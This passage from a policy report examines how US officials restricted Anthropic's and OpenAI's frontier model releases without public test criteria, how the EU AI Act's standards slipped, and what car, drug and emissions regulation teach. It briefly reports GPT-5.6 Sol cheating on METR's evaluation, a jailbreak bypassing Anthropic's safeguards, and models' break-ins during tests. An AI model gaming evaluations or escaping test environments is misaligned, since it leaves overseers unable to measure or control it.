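These were promises about future conduct, not scores that Fable 5 had to reach. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported for Fortune, but a developer couldn't test for that alignment.

Anthropic made one technical change, training a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had just led the Commerce Department to pull the model. CAISI has not published its own account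 because of the halt on its reports.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the federal government's request, two people told The Information. A source told Axios that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

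OpenAI confirmed the request two days later but did not say which offices had made it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had told the government who its preview partners were. But according to Quartz (2026), Altman wrote in a memo that there would be 20 partners and that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Altman's public complaint that he didn't like "the government picking the customers" suggests that the memo was more accurate.

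The only reported criterion, from an unnamed source, was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) show that whether this description fits depends on the test. AISI found that the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts. The newer version of Mythos Preview had managed six, so the two were about equal on that range. But Irregular, the security firm that also built Anthropic's faulty exercises, judged Sol on a par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. Sol's average success rate on Irregular's long attack scenarios was 28%, about three percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 had been released to the public without any such request from the government.

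Other results were mixed. Sol never finished Doing Life, an AISI range with better defences, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. OpenAI rated Sol below its own "Critical" level because the model could not turn the flaws it found in well-protected software into complete working attacks. METR tried to measure the length of software task Sol could complete, but detected so much cheating that it did not consider the result robust. An official with all these results could have defended either releasing the model immediately or holding it back.

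OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The White House agreed to the release only after more meetings and safety evaluations, according to an Axios report cited in Republic World's *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 for Everyone After US Delayed Release*. Nobody has published what those evaluations measured or what result was good enough.

### What is on the record

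| Decision | On the record | From unnamed sources or leaked memos |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June: foreign nationals lose access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The restriction, and Anthropic's account of the Amazon report | Which officials pushed for it, and how little CAISI's tests mattered |
| 26–30 June: Commerce lifts the controls | Extracts from Lutnick's letters, and Anthropic's commitments | Who in the White House pressed for a settlement |
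| 26 June: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | The government's request, and OpenAI's reluctance | Which offices asked, the "Mythos-like" criterion and the number of partners |
| 9 July: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | The release, and test results from OpenAI, AISI and private testers | The White House's approval, and the evaluations before it |

Most of the explanation for these decisions is in the right-hand column. Transformer attributed the Anthropic ban to a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. It also reported that Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Some of this comes from other outlets' reporting and some from unnamed people, so the details may be wrong.

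According to the same article, CAISI played a minor role in both cases. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the Anthropic model could do and held technical meetings with the company and officials after the department's ban. No CAISI finding on GPT-5.6 has become public.

### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The government did not announce when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

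It does not seem to have come out since. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that there was still no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and later news coverage has reported no publication. The administration has put more weight on the companies' own promises in the September Accord. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treated this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. It also described a new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which Trump announced on 4 October. The force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

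The September dispute over AISI's access suggested that government review may still be under way, but outsiders can't tell whether it follows the framework.

### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider is well placed to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE check the assessments, though this would take extra time and money. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

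The order divides the work of building the benchmark among three departments, so the NSA doesn't write the standard alone. It also isn't unusual for one agency to write a standard and apply it, as the American car safety regulator does. But carmakers can read the standard and see the results. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that with a classified threshold, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. The developer can ask, but it would have to trust the NSA's answer, and an error in the benchmark could last for years without anyone outside government noticing.

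### Was any of it voluntary?

Anthropic's case plainly wasn't voluntary. OpenAI called its own arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026), and formally it was, since no order required the company to limit GPT-5.6. Washenko (2026) was sceptical, putting "So much for voluntary review" under the headline of *OpenAI Will Initially Only Release ChatGPT 5.6 To Government-Approved Customers*. The think tank Third Way, which wants compulsory vetting, argued that a government veto over releases is "already the status quo". In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) says she thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

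The timing supports the critics, because OpenAI announced its limited preview two weeks after Anthropic lost its best products in one evening. But the Axios source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic ban, so it might have accepted a staged launch anyway. I still think "voluntary" is misleading. A company can refuse the review, but the government has shown that it can shut down a model by another route, without published criteria or notice.

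### The case for speed and secrecy

Officials had reasons to hurry. The administration wanted to find threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before companies released the tools widely, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* in The Straits Times. It worried especially about Chinese and Russian intelligence agencies. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. An official who believed that a bypass had given anyone access to Mythos-class hacking ability could hardly have waited seven weeks for a benchmark.

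The administration also wanted to avoid slowing the industry down. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI among the order's aims. A short, optional review suits the second aim better than a licensing system would.

There is also a reasonable case for some secrecy, for the same reasons that AISI keeps its test details confidential. Developers also want to protect their trade secrets, and the order promises confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. De Mooy accepts that pre-release review is reasonable in principle and that some technical detail should stay classified. But she points out that export rules have for decades published plain thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its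 assessment methods secret. The need to classify a benchmark also doesn't explain why the White House is withholding an unclassified framework.

OpenAI and Anthropic objected mostly to how officials had decided, and much less to government testing. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", and objected mainly to officials choosing his customers. OpenAI accepted the delay as the quickest way to a full launch but didn't want it to become the "long-term default". Anthropic went further. While protesting against the ban, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

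### What the missing test cost

The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days and got GPT-5.6 about two weeks late. The order also hurt the people it was supposed to help. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June, and the ban cut off the newest version just as they were due to start using it for defence. By 30 June, only some American organisations had it back, and Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its international partners. European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. The disruption was modest compared with a serious cyberattack, but there is no public evidence that either restriction prevented one.

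The government also lost a chance to learn from the two cases. Without a stated limit or a published result, nobody can check whether Fable 5 was more dangerous on 12 June than on 1 July, or compare it with GPT-5.6. Anthropic pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

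For Fable 5, a public test would probably have changed the outcome if it had included that comparison with existing tools. Anthropic had established by the evening of the ban that other public models could find the same flaws, and CAISI could have checked that claim in days without new science. The choice of rule would have mattered more than the quality of the test. If the rule counted a bypass only when it added something dangerous, the Amazon finding would have been a weak reason to withdraw the model. If the rule allowed no bypasses, Fable 5 would have failed, but Anthropic believes that every other model would fail too.

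GPT-5.6 might have faced the same delay under a public test. Its seven successes on The Last Ones would have put it above any limit designed to catch Mythos Preview. The main benefit to OpenAI would have been knowing in advance what the limit was and what it had to do to get clearance.

Even a good test would have helped only if officials had used it. CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before the ban, but the Commerce Department acted on a report from Amazon researchers instead. A published threshold would have made that decision harder to defend, but the department could still have ignored the test result.

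## What happened when the European Union wrote the rules first?

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before anyone had agreed how to test much of what the law requires. Private bodies were to write the technical standards for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing. For general-purpose models, independent experts were to write a code of practice, and the AI Office would later enforce the law. The standards came late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties that relied on them. The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025.

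### How the standards system works

Most of the Act's detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, policing and border control. Annex I covers AI that works as a safety part in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, explains that makers of both kinds must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

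The law states these requirements broadly. The Commission then asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to turn them into technical specifications. A joint committee writes a draft and opens it for comment in a stage called the enquiry, and the national members normally hold a formal vote on it. The Commission checks the published standard against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this listing creates the presumption that a product following the standard meets the legal requirement. A company can ignore the standard, but it then has to convince the authorities some other way that its product complies.

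The EU has regulated products such as toys and lifts this way for decades, which spares legislators from arguing over test methods. It also means that people outside government, including experts from companies that will have to pass the tests, write most of them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up a complaint from an organisation that had questioned how open the process was and how varied the committee's experts were.

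Outsiders can at least ask to see the finished standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing them. An American developer has no similar way to read the NSA's threshold for hacking ability.

### From "appropriate" accuracy to a test

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. The provider must state the system's level of accuracy, and how it was measured, in the product's instructions.

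In 2025 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a standard on accuracy. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) called for the requested standards to include, where applicable, test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". One draft that followed, prEN 18281, covers how to choose, apply and interpret measures of accuracy for computer vision systems, which interpret images, according to the German standards body DIN. Its published scope does not include a minimum score.

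Suppose a company sells a camera system that watches students in an exam and flags those who seem to be cheating, a use that Annex III covers. Out of 10,000 students, 100 cheat. The system flags 90 of them, and also 495 of the 9,900 honest students. The table compares this system with one that never flags anyone.

| Measure | Calculation | Camera system | System that flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
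| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all students | 95% | 99% |
| Recall | cheats flagged ÷ all cheats | 90% | 0% |
| Precision | cheats flagged ÷ all students flagged | 15% | – |

The useless system scores higher on plain accuracy. Under a good standard, the company would also report recall and precision, and would test on students like those it will watch. But someone still has to decide whether 495 false accusations are acceptable in return for catching 90 cheats. Engineers have known for decades how to calculate these measures. In this case the Act lacks a judgement about how much error people should have to tolerate, and more testing would not supply it.

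A single error limit for all high-risk systems would make no sense, since the tolerable error for an exam camera differs from that for a cancer scanner. Lawmakers could set limits for one use at a time, but the Act lets the provider decide first. An authority that disagrees would have to argue that the provider's chosen level was not "appropriate", without an official figure to cite.

Work on the accuracy standard for all kinds of AI systems is at an earlier stage. In late 2025, a single draft covered both accuracy and robustness, which is how well a system copes with errors and unexpected inputs, according to an information sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. The committee later moved accuracy to a separate document, which will contain "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Germany's project for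 this draft began on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. That was two days after the accuracy requirement was originally due to apply.

### How the deadlines slipped

The Commission first asked for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. In June 2025, the Commission replaced its request with one that listed ten subjects and set a deadline of 31 August, ten weeks away. There were still no harmonised standards by that date.

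In October 2025 the two bodies decided to speed up their work on the standards. If national members approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote, publish the draft, and deal with any comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described this as exceptional and temporary. They also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

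The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It describes a quality management system, meaning how a company should organise and check its own work on AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It does not measure how well any AI system performs. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the standard as gaining legal effect on 14 October. Standards on most other subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, were still in draft that summer, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

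By then the EU had changed the timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act so that the high-risk duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if it never did. This was close to a legal rule that regulation should wait for tests. The European Parliament wanted fixed dates so that companies could plan. It backed its version by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

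The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has fixed dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of high-risk duties would have applied.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

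If the standards are late again, the duties will apply anyway unless lawmakers pass another amendment. iTeh Standards, an online catalogue, forecasts publication of the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, in January 2027 and the computer vision standard in March 2027. That would leave some time before the duties apply, but the Commission would still have to review both standards before they gained legal effect.

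The delay will last beyond 2027 for some people. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so a company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

### Were late standards the real reason?

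The regulation attributes the delay partly to late standards and guidance. Without them, a company would have had to guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy was and defend its guess to national authorities that might disagree with each other. But the regulation also says that member states were slow to set up those authorities and the system for assessing products, a problem that better tests would not have solved.

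Slow committee work seems to have delayed the standards at least as much as difficult measurement science did. The draft on logging, which concerns the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, needs less measurement science than most. It was due to go out for comment in February 2025 but did so in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The computer vision draft, which is entirely about measurement, reached the same stage about five months late. However, this comparison covers only three or four drafts, and the committee reorganised the logging draft along the way.

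Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies miss their deadline. The regulation lists these specifications among the things that were late, so the Commission had not used this fallback in time.

Companies had been pressing for a delay throughout. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause, then proposed a postponement four months later. The omnibus also made changes unrelated to the missing standards. It weakened the duty to train staff in AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery largely out of the Act and gave member states until August 2027 to open regulatory sandboxes. It also tightened the law by banning AI systems that make fake nude images of real people and giving the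 AI Office new powers.

Late standards alone were probably enough to force some postponement. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* cites them as a reason, and a large majority in Parliament accepted the case. Lobbying and worries about competitiveness better explain why lawmakers reopened so much else at the same time. It is harder to tell how much these pressures also lengthened the delay, because people who wanted a longer one could always point to the standards.

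### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, before CEN and CENELEC had finished their standards. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would.

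In Article 55, Parliament and the member states required these evaluations to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No such standards existed at the time, as Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*.

Independent experts wrote the code of practice that filled this gap, after consulting companies, researchers and others. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs decides in advance how much risk it will accept, evaluates its model for dangers such as hacking and weapons, and reports to the AI Office before release. The code asks for scientifically sound, reproducible evaluations but sets no particular test or passing score. In the first section's terms, its requirements are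 processes rather than performance standards.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Microsoft did too, according to the news site Arab48, but Meta refused in 2025. The code is voluntary and has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. Companies can still use it to show how they meet their duties.

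The code took less time than the standards partly because it had less legal force. It also covered only a small number of large companies, whereas the high-risk standards have to work for businesses in dozens of industries. It did not need the agreement of every national standards body, and it could leave the hardest question, how much risk is too much, to the companies. That got the rules running on time, but companies that set their own limits are still partly assessing themselves.

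### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office does most of the work.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Publicly reported use by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Yes, since late August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, using its own staff or independent experts, with access that can extend to source code | None |
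| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Under the EU's law, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the company's information is not enough. It can then require the company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". So although the EU wrote the law before it had tests, the AI Office cannot use one of its strongest powers unless it can carry out or commission a convincing evaluation.

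The EU can also fine companies that refuse to hand over information or give access to a model, a power AISI does not have. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that this applies wherever the company is based.

The July amendments gave the AI Office broader powers over products that companies build on their own models, such as chatbots. For these products, it can enter business premises in the EU, seal records and impose daily penalties until a company cooperates.

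The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it has held them with developers since 2025. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the Commission to use its formal powers only where these talks fail. Informal talks can fix problems quickly, but outsiders can't see what a company changed or what the officials let pass.

### Who would run the tests?

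The AI Office has more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers and policy specialists as well as technical experts, so its testing team must be smaller. The amended Act requires the office to have "adequate resources", and the regulation's preamble says it should have enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Neither gives a number, and both leave funding to the normal EU budget process.

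The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can advise on methods and alert it to dangerous models. Article 92 also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Hiring evaluators is quicker than training them, but the evaluations are still hard.

In an October interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that models had become so advanced that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that the work needed talent, expertise and enough time. The Commission had therefore sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should be done. It was still explaining this fourteen months after the duty to evaluate began.

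### The first use of the powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests in the last week of August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked developers of advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. Early reports suggested that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Virkkunen later said that about 20 requests concerned those subjects and about ten concerned security.

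The Commission at first declined to name the companies. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The request to the two American companies followed the summer's break-ins by their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had decided the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

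Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Virkkunen argues that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the narrower reading is right, the law may not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

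A request for information is only a step before a possible formal investigation, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). It doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The EU has shown that it can make companies answer questions without finished tests of its own, but not yet that it can evaluate a frontier model well enough to justify forcing a change.

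### Did the EU regulate before it could measure?

The high-risk rules are the critics' best evidence. Lawmakers set a date for requirements that depended on dozens of technical documents, then had to postpone it days before it arrived. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had waited lost nothing. If a government keeps announcing and withdrawing deadlines, companies also learn not to take the next one seriously.

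The wider politics may be worse. Policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks the Act has faltered and that enforcing it against the leading developers is politically fragile, according to the summary of his argument in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The White House's intervention over AISI makes that worry hard to dismiss.

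Supporters of the Act reply that nobody would have written the standards without it. The evidence supports this for the high-risk rules, because CEN and CENELEC began that work at the Commission's request and in response to the draft law. There is some support on general-purpose models too. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including the EU, and found that only the EU among them legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the testing bodies they found had no power to act on their test results. So far, few governments that built a testing body have gone on to impose binding duties.

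However, demand for measurement can also arise without a law. No statute required AISI to build The Last Ones or CAISI to test DeepSeek's models, and those offices have produced much of the best public evidence on what frontier models can do. The EU's law added a duty on companies to evaluate their models and a regulator that can demand to see the results, but it did not by itself produce better tests.

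The critics' charge fits the high-risk rules much better than the rules for general-purpose models. Even for the high-risk rules, the mistake was more in the timetable than in the decision to legislate. The Commission could have asked for standards earlier, prepared common specifications as a backup, or started with the duties that needed no technical standard.

### A taskforce for evaluation standards

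Paskov and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the gap for general-purpose models: a standing EU taskforce of vetted independent researchers who would write and update standards for evaluations. They want each evaluation to have four qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the result reflects what happened in the test and not a flaw in the method, such as a quirk in how testers worded the questions.
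- **External validity:** the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Meta, for example, tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but its tests did not allow for users who cheaply remove the safeguards by further training.
- **Reproducibility:** someone else who uses the same data, code and conditions gets a consistent result.
- **Portability:** different organisations can run the test on their own equipment without rebuilding it. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, already helps with this.

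The taskforce could sit within the scientific panel, whose duties already include helping to develop evaluation methods. It could also join the Act's advisory forum, where CEN has a permanent seat, which would make it easier to turn the taskforce's work into European and international standards. The researchers warn that rigid standards could do harm, because testers' methods have to change as models do. They also suggest including companies' commitments to the taskforce in the code of practice.

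The finished code calls for the first three qualities, and the Commission's guidance to companies on outside evaluations partly overlaps with it. A dedicated group would still help keep the methods current. AISI ran short of sufficiently hard hacking tasks within months, while the EU's logging draft reached public comment 15 months late, and a process that slow could not keep a test for frontier models up to date.

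The taskforce's standards could make companies' results comparable and help officials spot weak tests, but they would not settle how much danger is too much. Each company that signs the code would still set its own limit. If the EU wants a common limit, the Commission or the legislature will have to choose it and defend it in public, as with the number of false accusations to accept from the exam camera.

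## Have regulators in other fields had to build their own tests first?

Regulators of cars, medicines, exhaust fumes, aircraft and face recognition have had to decide whether they could make rules before they had a good test. Cars were the only one of these fields in which a court told an American regulator that it could not enforce a rule until it had a better test. The other fields relied on tests that companies ran, or on tests that officials had written for another purpose. Their worst failures mostly came later, when a test did not account for something about how people used the product.

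### Cars

In 1966 Congress passed a car safety law that required each federal standard to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to "be stated in objective terms". The agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its first standards in February 1967, without waiting for crash tests. One of them, Standard 208, required carmakers to fit seat belts, which an inspector can check by looking.

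The agency ran into trouble when it moved from requiring specific equipment to requiring a level of protection. Only 20–30% of people wore lap belts, and 1–5% wore a lap belt with a shoulder strap. So in 1969 the agency proposed protection that would work without the passenger doing anything, which in practice meant airbags. By August 1975, every new car would have to keep the forces on crash dummies below set limits in tests that included a 30 mph collision with a barrier. Several carmakers sued, and the Sixth Circuit decided the case in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972).

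The agency had borrowed its dummy from the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional association, which had written the specification for researchers. The society's own subcommittee said the document could serve only as a guide. The court found that it left three important things open:

- The neck could be stiff or flexible, which changed the force on the head.
- The test of the chest's springiness allowed very different chests.
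- Nothing fixed how to build the head.

Two dummies could therefore both meet the specification and give different readings in the same crash, so a car might pass in the maker's laboratory and fail in the government's. The agency admitted the problem but called the dummy the best available. It also promised not to penalise a carmaker if a difference between dummies explained a failed test. The court called this promise "illusory", because officials would still be using their own judgement to decide who had complied.

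The judges said that an objective test had to give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance had to depend on instruments, not on anyone's opinion. They held that the government could make companies invent safety devices but couldn't make them invent the test as well. They struck out the paragraph on the dummy and told the agency to delay the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after it had specified a better dummy. According to a paper by Rhule on the agency's website, the agency wrote new specifications and in 1973 created Part 572, the section of federal regulations that contains them.

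This ruling is the strongest precedent here for testing first, but it is narrower than it may sound. The judges interpreted the word "objective" in one statute, and they left in force every part of Standard 208 that did not depend on the dummy. They objected to a performance standard without a reliable test, and carmakers still had to fit belts. One of the three judges, William Miller, thought even this went too far. He argued that the law treated a safety standard and the method of checking it as separate, so the agency could set the limits first and have the industry help develop the test. He feared that the majority had indefinitely postponed a device that would save lives.

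Miller was right about the delay, but the dummy caused little of it. The agency had new specifications for the dummy within about a year. Officials under several presidents then revised the airbag plan, and the agency cancelled it in 1981. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency had not properly justified the cancellation, and carmakers began phasing in automatic protection with their 1987 models.

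In 1972 the judges declined to consider whether the earlier dummy was a good guide to what happens to a human body, because its inconsistency was enough to decide the case. The test with the better dummy was repeatable for more than 20 years, but the dummy represented a man of average size, so the test left out many of the people who ride in cars. Airbags powerful enough to stop such a man without a seat belt could kill children and small adults who sat close to them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later rewrote the rule, as a 1998 law required, and added tests with dummies of different sizes, partly to reduce those deaths.

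### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies can sell, but it runs very few of the trials behind those decisions. In 1938 it gained the power to review drugs before sale, a year after a company dissolved a drug in a poisonous liquid and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, killing more than 100 people. No law had required the company to check that the mixture was safe. The new law made companies send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a drug, but it didn't require any particular test.

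This was enough to prevent at least one disaster. Around 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety. While she waited, doctors elsewhere discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, and it never went on general sale in the United States. Kelsey was able to hold up the drug without a government test because she had the expertise to see that the company's evidence was weak and the legal power to delay approval.

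In 1962 Congress went further and required companies to show that their drugs worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". It left the FDA to define that phrase, and the agency did so in detail only in 1970. A trial now needed a clear plan, a suitable comparison group and steps to limit bias. Drug companies fought these criteria in court, and in 1973 the Supreme Court sided with the FDA. Congress could set the requirement before the details were settled because scientists already had a good method for testing drugs. British researchers had published a randomised trial of a tuberculosis drug in 1948.

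The FDA had also approved thousands of drugs before 1962 on safety evidence alone, so it asked the National Academy of Sciences, a body of independent scientists, to review whether they worked. Today a company usually discusses its trial plan with the FDA, then pays for the trial and runs it or hires a contractor to do so. Officials can stop a trial they consider dangerous, inspect the hospitals involved and analyse the raw data themselves.

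The danger of relying on companies' trials is that a company may read its own results generously. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, is a well-known example. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, and Merck suggested that the older drug protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a longer trial of about 2,600 people found more heart attacks and strokes among those taking it than among those on a placebo after 18 months of use. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then.

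A government laboratory running the same short trials would probably have missed the danger too. The trials needed to be larger and longer, and the FDA needed the power to demand further studies after a drug went on sale. Congress expanded that power in 2007.

### Exhaust emissions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had nearly everything that advocates of testing first could ask for. It had its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, a published test, a numerical limit and the power to keep a car off the market. California had developed a standard driving pattern for measuring exhaust in the 1960s, before the first federal limits, which applied to 1968 models and used that pattern. Carmakers now run a car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds, measure the exhaust and send the results to the EPA, which repeats the test on some of the cars.

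Volkswagen cheated on this test for years. Starting with its 2009 models, it sold diesel cars with software that used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

Regulators learned of the problem from outsiders. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road. They put portable instruments in the cars and published their results in 2014. The limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, was 0.07 grams per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that amount, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed the California regulator's laboratory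 test, which runs cars on rollers. A BMW stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so it was hard to blame the instruments or diesel engines in general.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars. California tested them again in 2015, and they still exceeded the limit. The company admitted what it had done only after the EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The EPA's formal notice of violation, on 18 September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars in the United States and put their emissions at up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It agreed to settlements of up to $14.7 billion with American owners and regulators in 2016, and to $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties the next year.

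The EPA had been warned in 1998, when it settled with seven makers of truck engines that also ran cleaner in the official test than on the highway. Regulators later added road measurements to their truck checks, but they still tested diesel cars mostly on rollers. A week after the Volkswagen notice, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests they could not predict, and from 2017 the EU required road tests for new types of car.

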